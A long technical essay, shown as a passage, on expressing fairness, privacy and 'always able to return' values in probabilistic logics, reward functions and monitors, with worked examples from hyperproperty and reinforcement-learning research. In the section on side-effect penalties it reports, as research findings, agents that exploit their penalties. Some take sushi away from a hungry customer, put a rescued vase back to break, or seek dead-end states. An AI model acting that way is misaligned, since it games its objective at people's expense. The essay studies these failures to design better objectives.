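PCTL, a standard logic for probabilistic systems, replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with limits on probability. It can express that a woman's chance of getting a job is at least 0.4, but it can't compare her chance with a man's. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, add variables for states, so that one formula can refer to several starting points at once. If "woman" and "man" label the states in which an application begins, half of demographic parity becomes

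```
∀x. ∀y. (woman_x ∧ man_y) → P(F hired_y) − P(F hired_x) ≤ 0.1
```

The other half exchanges the two probabilities.

Two starting states can give the same chance of reaching a goal by different routes. In an example from Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, the system reaches its goal from one state with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, and from another with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2. Both come to 0.44. We might read the states as two applicants with different chances of an immediate offer and of a second interview, which succeeds one time in five for either of them. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm checks a given formula in time polynomial in the size of the system.

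HyperPCTL contains PCTL, so it can also express properties that the trace distribution does not determine. For example, if the two drinks machines choose each drink with probability 1/2, "once the coin is in, the chance that coffee comes next is 1/2" is true of the late machine and false of the early one. The hiring formula doesn't need this extra power, because it uses only the chances from each starting state.

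A related logic, HyperPCTL*, names randomly drawn paths. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) proves that HyperPCTL* is strictly more expressive than PCTL*, in which each probability operator draws a single path without naming it. With named paths, a formula can limit the probability that a lender who receives the same file twice decides differently each time.

### Estimating rates from one long run

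An auditor often has only one run to study, such as a year of a company's decisions. Baumeister and colleagues cut such a run into separate trials, each containing all the events that concern one person, and estimate the rates by counting. This assumes that the trials don't affect each other. The assumption would fail, for example, if the company had only one vacancy.

The first few trials could easily cause a false alarm, so the monitor mixes the counts with an initial guess:

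```
estimate = (number hired + guess × weight) / (number of applicants + weight)
```

In the hiring simulation, the guess is 0.5 and the weight is 24. If the company refuses its first three women and hires its first two men, the raw hiring rates are 0 for women and 1 for men. The estimates are 12/27, or about 0.44, and 14/26, or about 0.54, so they differ by just under the alarm threshold of 0.1. The monitor raised no alarm for the fair company but raised alarms constantly for the unfair one after about time point 85.

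Baumeister and colleagues also tested the monitor on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend within two years. The records came from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The monitor checked for equalized odds, which requires the tool to rate similar shares of each group as high risk among people who did not reoffend, and likewise among people who did. Confirming that a person has not reoffended takes two years, so the monitor could not reach a verdict during that time. After that, it took less than a month to detect unfairness between African-American and European-American defendants.

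Group fairness is a condition on the trace distribution, even when it is stated in terms of long-run rates. "In the long run, the two hiring rates differ by at most 0.1" is a condition on a single endless trace. If it must hold on every trace, a company that gives every applicant a 0.5 chance of being hired violates it, because in one possible trace the company refuses every woman and hires every man. That trace has probability zero, like the printer's endless run of luck for one office. Requiring the condition to hold with probability 1 excuses such traces, but makes it a condition on the trace distribution. One long run is good evidence about that distribution because, in independent trials, observed rates almost certainly approach the true probabilities.

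Monitors for ordinary temporal properties are usually finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) notes that such monitors cannot check statistical properties and instead uses monitors with counters.

A difference in rates need not mean that anyone acted unfairly. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) examined content moderation in the Google Play Store in December 2025, using reports that EU law requires. Automated systems made over 90 percent of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80 percent, though it approached 100 percent at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the store may have too few moderators who are fluent in some languages. But the figures don't show whether automated decisions were worse, or whether the content in each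 language was comparable.

### The same person in another group

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Changing only the group in her file is not enough to check this, because her group may have influenced her schooling, job or address. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that if it were enough, counterfactual fairness would be indistinguishable from individual fairness.

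To work out what would have changed, one needs a causal model. It consists of background variables that nobody observes, variables that people do observe, and an equation for how each observed variable depends on the others. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what is known about the person to infer her background variables.
2. Set her group to the other value.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on her group, keeping the background variables the same.

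Suppose she has group a and other observed attributes x. A decision procedure is counterfactually fair if, for every such a and x, every other group b and every decision y,

```
P(decision would be y in group a | x, a) = P(decision would be y in group b | x, a)
```

Both sides concern the same actual person, so both use the facts x and a to infer her background.

Two systems can have the same trace distribution but differ on this. Suppose an employer hires everyone who passes a test. Half the people in each of two groups know only algebra, and the other half know only geometry. In the first system, everyone takes an algebra test. In the second, group 1 takes an algebra test and group 2 takes a geometry test.

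| Applicant knows | First world, group 1 | First world, group 2 | Second world, group 1 | Second world, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | hired | hired | hired | refused |
| Geometry | refused | refused | refused | hired |

The labels record an applicant's group, her test result and the decision, but not her knowledge or the subject of the test. If the groups are equally large, both worlds have the same four traces, each with probability 1/4. An applicant in group 1 who passes must know algebra. In the first world, she would also have passed as a member of group 2, but in the second she would have had to take the geometry test and would have failed. The first world is counterfactually fair, whereas in the second everybody's result depends on their group.

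The state diagram may not distinguish the two worlds either. Suppose it has one state for each group, from which an applicant passes or fails with probability 1/2. The diagram is the same for both worlds, so they are bisimilar. It shows what can happen to members of each group, but not whether one person would get the same result in either group. In this model, counterfactual fairness is neither a hyperproperty nor a branching-time property, even if those properties can refer to probabilities.

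A richer model can bring counterfactual fairness back into either class. If the labels record what each applicant knows, it is a hyperproperty requiring any two traces with the same knowledge to have the same decision. If the diagram instead fixes an applicant's knowledge in a hidden state before assigning her group, a branching-time formula can require every path from that state to lead to the same decision.

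But someone has to know what to add, and Kusner and colleagues stress that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observed distribution, even when one can experiment on every variable. Assigning people to groups at random would not distinguish the two worlds here, because half of each group would pass in both. Kusner and colleagues also warn that an average effect of zero can hide strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half, as happens in the second world. They therefore treat counterfactual assumptions as conjectures that new data may overturn.

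Both worlds also satisfy demographic parity, so it does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. The example supports at least part of the claim in the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), which replies to a paper that equated the two.

### Treating group membership as a secret

Teuber and Beckert (2023) connect fairness to privacy in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*. They treat a person's group as a secret input and the decision as a public output. Noninterference then requires that changing the group alone never changes the decision. If the group is independent of the other inputs, noninterference implies demographic parity. Demographic parity does not imply noninterference, however. Their counterexample, which has the pattern of the second world, accepts a person exactly when her group's number equals another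 input.

This connection lets engineers use security tools to check for discrimination. In Germany, for example, employers deduct wage tax and church tax, and the government's program for calculating them takes a person's religion as an input. The program has about 1,500 lines, and its 35 inputs have too many combinations to test them all. Teuber and Beckert analysed the versions for 2015 to 2023 with an automatic information-flow tool and proved that religion never affects the wage tax.

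They also measure how far a program with yes-or-no decisions departs from noninterference. For each value u of the other inputs, they compare the groups with the highest and lowest chances of approval, then average the differences:

```
fairness spread = Σ over u of P(u) × (highest chance at u − lowest chance at u)
```

They apply this to three small loan programs, with ten age groups and credit scores from 1 to 10. The spread is 1 for the program that decides by age alone and 0 for the one that decides by score alone. The third program treats applicants with a score of 6 or 7 more strictly if they are older. Its spread is 0.2 if all scores are equally likely, and 0.3 if 30 percent of applicants have one of those two scores.

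These figures assume that age and score are independent. Teuber and Beckert then try an invented causal model in which age affects where people live, which in turn affects their score. They calculate the spread over the background variables, so that changing someone's age also changes her score. The program that ignores age now has a spread of 0.27, and the one that treats some older applicants more strictly has a spread of 0.23. The order has reversed because older applicants tend to get higher scores in this model, and the stricter rule partly cancels their advantage.

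Ignoring a person's group can therefore make a decision less fair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If members of one race also prefer red cars but do not drive more aggressively, the insurer overcharges them. It can correct for this only by taking race into account. Teuber and Beckert calculate a similar case with gender and engine power. Changing only a driver's gender would change the decision for 36 percent of drivers when the insurer uses engine power alone, and for none when it uses both engine power and gender.

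### One prize and two people

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond gave an example of fairness in a lottery. Someone must give an indivisible good to either Ann or Ben, who have equally strong claims to it. It is equally good for either to get it, yet tossing a fair coin seems better than giving it to Ann. This preference for the coin toss conflicts with expected utility theory, and Bradley and Stefansson consider it as significant as better-known puzzles about risk and ambiguity.

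Fairness here is a condition on the distribution over traces, as in the village raffle, because a fair coin and one that favours Ann produce the same set of traces with different probabilities.

Mark Machina's 1989 version adds a second decision. A mother has one treat for her two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either of them outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance.

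She can make the same choices before and after the toss, so Benjamin treats the two situations as one. But she wants the children to have equal chances from the start, and the toss has already given them that. If she accepted his argument every time, whoever lost could demand another toss, and perhaps nobody would ever get the treat.

Not everyone reasons like Machina's mother. Suppose household A already holds ten lottery tickets, and you must divide another ten, all blue, between A and household B. Most people give them all to B, so that both households have an equal chance of winning. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again, most split them equally. Anyone who follows this plan gives A a 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 chance of winning.

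*When Fairness Isn't Fair* reports a laboratory experiment in which such switches were the most common pattern. The experiment also tested whether people wanted to commit themselves in advance and what they planned to do, and the results strongly supported the view that they were consistent over time but cared about more than outcomes. They may want the chances to be equal whenever somebody can still choose. Expressing that value requires branching time as well as probabilities. Drawing a name and sealing it in an envelope can produce the same trace distribution as sealing a blank card and drawing the name later, but with the first procedure Ben's chance is already either 0 or 1 once the envelope is sealed.

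The philosopher John Broome responded to Diamond by describing the outcomes more fully. If Ann gets the good without a draw, someone has treated Ben unfairly, and Broome counts that unfairness as part of the outcome. "Ann gets it after a fair draw" and "Ann gets it without one" are then different outcomes, and the first can be better.

In the village raffle, this amounts to adding a label. If the model records whether the organiser used the drum, "nobody wins unless the organiser has used the drum" is a trace property, and an organiser who simply gives Ann the hamper violates it. But he could satisfy it and still cheat by filling the drum with Ann's tickets. We could also record the number of tickets for each person, how long he mixed them and so on. Each of these is a fact about a single course of events, but Ben may still have had no chance if the organiser cheated in a way that the model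 doesn't record.

The label "Ben had an equal chance of winning" would rule out every trick. Clarkson and Schneider write probabilities into the states, which allows such a label. A single trace then shows whether the draw was fair, so Broome's reply does turn the value into a trace property.

However, the label must also be true. If a trace records that Ben had a chance of 1/2, the system must have another trace in which he wins. Clarkson and Schneider define a separate hyperproperty that contains only the trace sets whose recorded probabilities are valid. Broome may be right that Ben suffers an unfairness as part of the outcome, but whether he suffers it depends on what else could have happened.

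## Can a reward or utility function carry these values?

In reinforcement learning, a designer usually tells an agent what to aim for with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward as high as possible on average. Decision theory allows more freedom, because a utility function u can assign any number to a whole trace. The expected utility of a policy π is then

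```
EU(π) = Σ over traces t of P(t under π) × u(t)
```

If the labels record states and actions, the total reward of a run is one such function.

Expected utility is linear in the trace distribution, so if someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, the expected utility of the result is exactly halfway between theirs. The amount of privacy the result provides need not be halfway between the amounts the two policies provide.

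### The secret coin

Suppose the secret bit h is the result of a fair coin toss, and an agent that sees h must print a bit o. There are four policies that don't use chance:

| Policy | Private? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always print 0 | yes | ½ [u(0, 0) + u(1, 0)] |
| Always print 1 | yes | ½ [u(0, 1) + u(1, 1)] |
| Print h | no | ½ [u(0, 0) + u(1, 1)] |
| Print not-h | no | ½ [u(0, 1) + u(1, 0)] |

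The expected utilities of the two private policies add up to

```
½ [u(0, 0) + u(1, 0) + u(0, 1) + u(1, 1)]
```

and those of the two leaking policies add up to the same number. If both private policies ranked above both leaking ones, the first sum would have to be larger. So no utility function on pairs (h, o) can produce that ranking. The coin doesn't need to be fair, since any bias in h gives each pair the same weight in both sums.

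This is because mixing two leaking policies can produce a private one, but a mixture's linear score can't exceed the higher of the two policies' scores. Choosing between the two leaking policies by a fair coin toss makes all four pairs equally likely, and so does choosing between the two private ones that way. An observer who can't see this extra toss learns nothing about h in either case.

A designer can still make one private policy the best. If printing 0 has utility 1 and printing 1 has utility 0, "always print 0" has an expected utility of 1. But the leaking policies get ½, which ranks them above "always print 1", a private policy that gets 0. That ranking would do no harm if training always found the best policy, but Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that it often can't in complex environments, so a reward must also rank the imperfect policies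 correctly.

They also show that a reward can't make both private policies optimal without making the leaking ones optimal too. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it can be described by listing the allowed actions in each state. To include both private policies, the list must allow both 0 and 1 for each secret, so it also allows the agent to print h. Their own example is the task "always go in the same direction". For the same reason, no reward makes a random choice the only optimal policy, so none can favour the coin toss in Diamond's example.

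### Averaging first

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. One method applies a nonlinear function to each run's total reward and then averages the results, while another averages the total rewards first and then applies the function. They prove that the first method can express exactly what an arbitrary utility function on traces can, so it fails for the secret coin.

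The second method succeeds. Let the agent receive 1 for printing 1 when h is 0, −1 for printing 1 when h is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward x is

```
x = ½ [P(o = 1 if h = 0) − P(o = 1 if h = 1)]
```

If we score the policy by −x², both private policies score 0 and both leaking policies score −0.25. The fair coin-flipping program also scores 0, and a program that prints h with probability 0.9 scores −0.16. The score thus measures how much the output depends on the secret.

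With three possible secrets, two such rewards are enough if each compares a different pair. Subramani and colleagues prove that functions of several expected rewards can express exactly as much as functions of the whole trace distribution. In general, this may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent could learn any differentiable objective of this kind by following its gradient, which would include −x².

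However, the score applies to a policy rather than to a run. When the agent prints a 0, we can't tell from that run how much credit it should get for privacy.

### Training on HyperLTL formulas

Another way past the limit is to score pairs of runs. Suppose we run a policy twice, with a new secret each time, and give it 1 point if the outputs agree. Both private policies always score 1, while both leaking ones score ½ on average. The fair coin-flipping program also scores ½, because this test is a version of observational determinism and is just as strict.

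Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, train agents on comparisons between traces. Their system, HypRL, takes a HyperLTL formula and learns one policy for each quantified trace. In their main example, a firefighting robot and a medical robot work in a burning area. For every path of the firefighter, there should be a path of the medic such that they put out all the fires, reach all the victims and stay close together. The medic must also not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has dealt with it. HypRL works in three steps:

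1. It replaces each "for some trace" with a Skolem function, a rule that picks this trace based on the traces before it. The medic's path thus becomes a function of the firefighter's.
2. It turns the formula into a robustness score, which measures how far the traces are from violating or satisfying it. "The distance is less than 3" scores 3 minus the distance. "And" and "always" take the lowest score, "or" and "eventually" take the highest, and "not" reverses the sign. If the robots' distances are 1, 2 and 4, "the distance is always less than 3" scores −1.
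3. At each step, the score of the traces so far serves as the reward for a standard learning algorithm.

In one set of tests, two robots had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with the same learning algorithm on its own and with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions:

| Map | Steps: alone / shield / HypRL | Collisions: alone / shield / HypRL |
|---|---|---|
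| ISR | 28.0 / 17.4 / 7.6 | 0.19 / 0 / 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 / 75.2 / 11.9 | 0.28 / 0 / 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 / 11.5 / 12.5 | 0.01 / 0 / 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 / 33.5 / 23.2 | 0.20 / 0 / 0 |

HypRL was the fastest on three maps. The formula forbids collisions, but on two of those maps HypRL averaged more collisions than the algorithm alone. On the smallest fire map, a grid of nine cells, the robots needed about 144 steps to rescue all the victims, compared with 787 for an agent trained on hand-written rewards. HypRL also collected more treasure in a diving game and solved more instances of an undecidable domino-matching puzzle.

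HypRL maximises the probability that one sampled group of traces satisfies the formula, whereas HyperLTL quantifies over all the traces of a system. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally likely secrets and prints 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest. Two random runs agree with probability 0.998, but the program always exposes anyone who has that one secret.

The sampled traces also come from different policies, which suits a team of robots but not privacy. Suppose the formula is noninference, which requires a matching run with a dummy secret, and each policy chooses both its secret and its output. The first policy could print its secret while the second always chose the dummy secret and copied the first's output. Every sampled pair would then satisfy the formula, but a system that ran only the first policy would leak its secret, because it could not produce the second policy's traces. None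 of the main benchmarks concerns privacy.

A high average score doesn't guarantee a high probability of success either. Hsu and colleagues score "the robots never collide" as the smallest distance between the robots minus 1. A pair of policies that keeps the robots 2 cells apart in every run scores 1. A pair that keeps them 11 cells apart in half the runs but makes them collide in the other half averages (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. A learner that maximises the average would choose the second pair, even though it fails half the time.

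### Always being able to return

Even a function of the whole trace distribution may not be enough to capture values about options. Suppose an agent starts in a hall and can enter a room on the left or the right. In building 1 the left room's door locks behind the agent, and in building 2 the right room's door does.

| Policy | Trace in both buildings | Can it return in building 1? | Can it return in building 2? |
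|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | hall, left, left, … | no | yes |
| Go right and stay | hall, right, right, … | yes | no |

The agent never tries a door, so each policy has the same trace in both buildings. Any fixed utility function, or any fixed function of the trace distribution, must therefore rank the two policies the same way in both buildings. But someone who wants the agent to be able to return would prefer the right room in building 1 and the left room in building 2.

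Skalse and Abate call tasks like this modal, because they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which is AG EF start with the agent choosing the path. They define a modal reward function as one that takes the environment as an input:

```
R◇(s, a, τ)
```

Here s is a state, a is an action and τ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, R◇ could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent can't return to the start.

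Their theorem has two parts. First, for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way. Second, unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does this in every environment. The second part is true by definition, because "vacuous" means that some ordinary reward does match the modal reward in every environment. The theorem leaves open which tasks are vacuous, but the two buildings show that being able to return is not.

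The first part holds because a designer who knows the environment can mark its dead ends. In building 1, a penalty for entering the left room is enough. In building 2, the same penalty would keep the agent out of the safe room but not out of the dead end. The designer would need to know every state the agent can return from, but the point of reinforcement learning is to give an agent tasks in environments that nobody has mapped.

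Subramani and colleagues' comparison does not register this limit, because it allows a new objective for each environment. It does register another one. Suppose an artificial porter would refuse to open the back door if anyone asked, but nobody ever does. The trace distribution is the same as that of a porter who would agree, so no function of it can distinguish them. A function of the policy itself can, since a policy also specifies what the porter would do in situations that never arise. The main types of objective compare as follows, if one objective has to serve for both buildings:

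| Objective | Ranks private policies above leaking ones | Values the porter's willingness | Values being able to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility on traces | no | no | no |
| Function of an expected reward | yes, for one secret bit | no | no |
| Function of the trace distribution | yes | no | no |
| Function of the policy | yes | yes | no |
| Expected modal reward | no | no | yes |

A modal reward fails in the secret coin example because it acts as an ordinary reward in any one environment. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimise the most expressive objectives in general.

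Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm for modal tasks but have not implemented it. The designer describes each relevant ability as a side task with its own reward. For being able to return, the side task gives 1 for entering the start state. Let V(s′) be the highest expected total on this task from the next state s′, and let R be the reward for the agent's main job. The agent then receives

```
R(s, a, s′) × tanh(V(s′))
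```

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, so the agent gets no reward for entering a state from which it can't return. It learns estimates for its side tasks and its main task at the same time. It can learn how well it could do a side task without carrying it out, because it can learn about one policy while following another. As these estimates improve, so does the estimate of the modal reward.

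This formula works only if R is never negative. If the main job gives the agent a reward of -1 per step, entering a dead end cancels that negative reward, so the agent may seek dead ends out. Subtracting a penalty avoids this, and Skalse and Abate do so in another example. The algorithm also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An agent that has locked itself in can't do that, so it would have to learn in a simulator or with somebody to let it out.

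### Penalties for closing off states

Researchers were rewarding agents for keeping states reachable before the term "modal task" existed. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted agents to avoid needless damage without a list of everything they might damage. They subtract from the reward a penalty that depends on how far the current state departs from a baseline state. A strict ban on irreversible actions would prevent a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, a large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs.

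The simplest penalty depends only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline. Suppose four rooms A, B, C and D form a line with one-way doors between them, and the baseline is A. The agent gets the full penalty of 1 as soon as it enters B, so it has nothing more to lose by going on to D. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

```
penalty = average over states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(now; y), 0)
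```

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can reach y from x. If we count only whether it can get there at all, the penalty for entering B is 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach one of the four rooms, and the penalty for entering D is 3/4.

The choice of baseline also creates incentives:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to prevent all irreversible change, including other people's. In one test, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.
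- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it may undo its own work. After earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, it puts the vase back to break, as it would have done anyway.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its last action, neither problem arises. The penalty must then also look ahead, to catch damage that happens later.

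In small grid worlds, relative reachability with the last baseline avoided all of these problems. So did attainable utility, a generalisation by Turner and colleagues that replaces reachable states with rewards the agent could earn. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a method based on tasks the agent might have to do in future. Griffin and colleagues proposed distance-based penalties in 2022. Skalse and Abate count all of these methods as solutions to particular modal tasks.

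However, relative reachability gives every state equal weight and measures what the agent can reach. A state where a person has left a building counts no more than any other state, and the agent may be able to use doors that the person can't.

### Putting what could have happened into the outcome

A defender of expected utility can reply that each outcome should include not only h and o but also o′, the bit the agent would have printed if the secret had been different. Let the utility be 1 if o and o′ are equal and 0 otherwise. Both private policies then get 1 and both leaking ones get 0. The earlier argument no longer applies, because private and leaking policies no longer share any outcomes.

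Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, develop a general theory of this kind. Alongside Diamond's example, they discuss a puzzle due to Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

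People tend to prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Expected utility can't allow this. Tickets 35–100 make no difference within either pair, and on the other tickets L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4. Preferring L2 to L1 therefore requires

```
u(£0) + 33 u(£2,500) < 34 u(£2,400)
```

and preferring L3 to L4 requires the opposite. One explanation is that winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had £2,400 for certain. Its value then depends on an option that she gave up.

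Bradley and Stefánsson start from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. They extend it to combinations of an actual world and the worlds that would have come about under other suppositions, of which the triple (h, o, o′) is a small example. In the extended theory, the preferences in both puzzles maximise desirability.

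They reserve the term "expected utility" for theories that value what happens in each state of the world without regard to what would have happened in others, so they don't use it here. They prove that such theories also require probabilistic independence between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, which often doesn't hold. For example, if a prize is in one of two boxes and you open the empty one, you know that you would have found the prize in the other. They conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility. If they are right, somebody who ranks all private policies above all leaking ones need not be irrational.

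Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that if we may enlarge outcomes with any feature, we can make any choice look rational, and decision theory becomes trivial. They criticise solutions that add "unfair" as a consequence without explaining what makes the outcome unfair. They themselves add only what would have happened, although they admit that they don't explain why this should matter morally. In *Desirability of Conditionals*, Stefánsson (2016) argues that the desirability of a counterfactual cannot be reduced to that of factual propositions.

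Another practical problem is that o′ does not appear in the trace. For a program that doesn't use chance, an engineer can find o′ by running the program again with the other secret, which amounts to comparing two traces. But the diarist's neighbour can't rerun an evening to see when the lamp would have gone out after a better day.

If the program tosses a coin after reading the secret, there may be no fact about what it would have printed. In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hajek challenges the view that there is an exact number of heads that 1,000 tosses would have produced, and he counts Bradley and Stefánsson among those who have defended versions of this view. Bradley and Stefánsson note that a more general form of their model does not require every such question to have a definite answer.

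Assuming a definite answer would not help here. If the coin would have landed independently under the other secret, o and o′ agree only half the time, so the fair coin-flipping program gets ½ even though it reveals nothing. Recording the probability of each output under the other secret would fix this, but it would put part of the trace distribution into each outcome, as the raffle label "Ben had an equal chance of winning" does.

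## What evidence can show that a system has such a property?

A designer who has trained an agent to protect a secret or keep an option open still needs to check whether it does. What she can find out depends on whether she can only run the system or also has a model of it.

### An observer who can restart the system

Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who knows nothing about how a system works. She sees each new state as the system produces it, and she can restart the system whenever she likes. At any point she has collected finitely many runs, each of finite length. From these runs she can learn some of what the system can do, but she can never rule out other behavior. Even if every run so far has begun with a or b, the next one may begin with c.

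A tester who sees everything the labels record, including secrets, needs only a finite collection of finite runs to prove that a system violates a safety hyperproperty. If k runs are always enough, the hyperproperty is k-safety. The rule about lift doors is 1-safety, because one journey with open doors proves a violation. The rule that a system must never output all ten shares of a secret is 10-safety. If the rule covers secrets with any number of shares, it is still a safety hyperproperty, but it is not k-safety for any k, since some secret may have more than k shares.

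Observational determinism is a 2-safety property. Once the secret-bit program has printed 0 in one run and 1 in another, no further run can make those two agree. Two runs are therefore enough to show that the copying program violates the property, as long as the tester tries both secrets.

For a liveness hyperproperty, by contrast, any finite collection of finite runs is contained in some trace set that satisfies the requirement. Generalized noninterference is an example. The copying program violates it, but the coin-flipping program satisfies it and can produce every run that the copying program can. So however often the tester restarts the copying program, she can't rule out that she is watching the coin-flipping one.

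She can't establish generalized noninterference either, because the program might start to copy its secret at a later step than any she has watched. If she knew in advance that it prints a single bit and then stops changing, she could establish the property by seeing all four combinations of secret and output.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. For example, a medical system may have to keep records confidential and eventually notify patients whenever someone reads their records. If confidentiality means observational determinism, two runs can expose a leak. But no finite run can prove that a notification will never come.

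"Opening is always possible" is even harder to test. Doors A and B have the same trace set, so even a tester who had seen every complete trace could not tell which door she had. She could watch door A stay shut for a million steps, or see door B open in every run so far. A warning light would not be enough to identify the door, because she would also have to know that a door never opens after the light comes on.

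| Requirement | Can finitely many runs refute it? | Can they establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The door never opens | yes, one run | no |
| Observational determinism | yes, two runs | no |
| Opening is possible at the start | no | yes, one run |
| Generalized noninterference | no | no |
| Opening is always possible | no | no |

Knowledge of probabilities can turn some of these failures into strong evidence. Suppose the tester knows that any output the program can print for a given secret has a probability of at least 0.01. If the program could print 0 when h is 1, the chance that it would print only 1 in 1,000 independent runs would be at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Without a lower limit on the probability, no number of runs would justify the conclusion that the program cannot print 0.

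It also helps if the tester can save a running system and start many copies from the same point. Suppose an ordinary shut door opens at the next step with probability 1/4. If she starts 100 copies from one saved state and none opens at the next step, the door has almost certainly jammed, because 100 copies of an ordinary door would all stay shut less than once in a trillion attempts.

### Running copies side by side

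Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety hyperproperty of one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of a larger system. The larger system comes from self-composition, with k copies of the original instead of just two:

1. Make k copies of the system, each with its own variables.
2. Run them in step, so that a state of the larger system is a list of k states, one from each copy.
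3. Write the requirement as a condition that every such list must meet.
4. Check that condition with the usual tools for safety properties.

For observational determinism, k is 2. The secret-bit programs have no public input, so the condition is simply that the two copies' outputs always agree:

| Program | Traces of one copy | Traces of two copies | Traces in which the outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
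| constant | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| copying | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| coin-flipping | 4 | 16 | 8 |

Only the constant program passes. For programs that terminate, the copies can also run one after the other, with the second copy's variables renamed.

Generalized noninterference needs something more, because it requires a third run to exist. Finkbeiner describes a method that treats this requirement as a game between two players. One builds the runs that "for every" introduces, one step at a time, and the other tries to build the matching run alongside them. If the second player has a winning strategy, the requirement holds, but it can also hold when she has none.

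For example, suppose a program prints two random bits, and for every run there must be another whose first bit equals the original run's second bit. Such a run always exists, but the second player has to choose its first bit before she sees the bit it must match. Adding a prophecy variable that reveals the later bit in advance solves the problem.

*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Schneider, 2021) presents joint work with Lamport that uses an existing logic, Lamport's temporal logic of actions (TLA), instead of a new one. Engineers in industry already use a specification language based on TLA. The method describes each run with its own set of variables. Generalized noninterference can then be written as an ordinary formula stating that if the first two sets of variables describe runs of the system, some values for the third set describe a run that combines those two runs. Schneider reports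 that formulas of this form can express every hyperproperty he and Lamport had encountered in the literature.

But the runs must be allowed to pause. Suppose a system alternates between public and secret steps. If one run takes a public step while the other takes a secret one, a third run that combined them moment by moment would have to take both steps at once, which the system never does. Lamport and Schneider therefore compare the third run with versions of the first two that may contain extra pauses.

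### Monitoring a system in use

A monitor watches a system while people are using it. Finkbeiner distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. In parallel monitoring, a fixed number of runs advance together, as when an engineer runs several copies of the system with different secrets. In sequential monitoring, runs arrive one after another, like the sessions of an online service, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

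A simple sequential monitor for a 2-safety property stores every run and compares each new one with all the earlier ones, so 1,000 runs require 499,500 comparisons. Storing the runs in a tree saves space, because runs with the same beginning share a branch. Some requirements also let the monitor keep fewer runs. For observational determinism, it only needs the longest run so far for each public input, because two runs that agree with the longest one also agree with each other up to the end of the shorter one.

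Such a monitor can report a violation, but reporting none doesn't prove that the system is observationally deterministic. Several runs can, however, establish some branching-time properties that a single run can't. For example, showing that a drinks machine can serve either tea or coffee first requires a run of each kind. *If At First You Don't Succeed* studies how much monitors can determine about branching-time properties when they may watch more than one execution of the same system.

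### An inspector who has the model

An inspector with a finite state diagram can settle all of these questions, and "always possible" becomes one of the easiest. To check AG EF p, she can proceed as follows:

1. Mark every state where p is true.
2. Mark every state with an arrow to a marked state, and repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
3. Check whether every state that the system can reach has a mark.

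For door B and p = "open", she marks o and then s, which has an arrow to o. She never marks the jammed state j, because its only arrow leads back to itself. Since the system can reach j, the formula fails. She needs to look at each arrow only a fixed number of times. Checking any CTL formula takes time at most proportional to the size of the diagram multiplied by the length of the formula.

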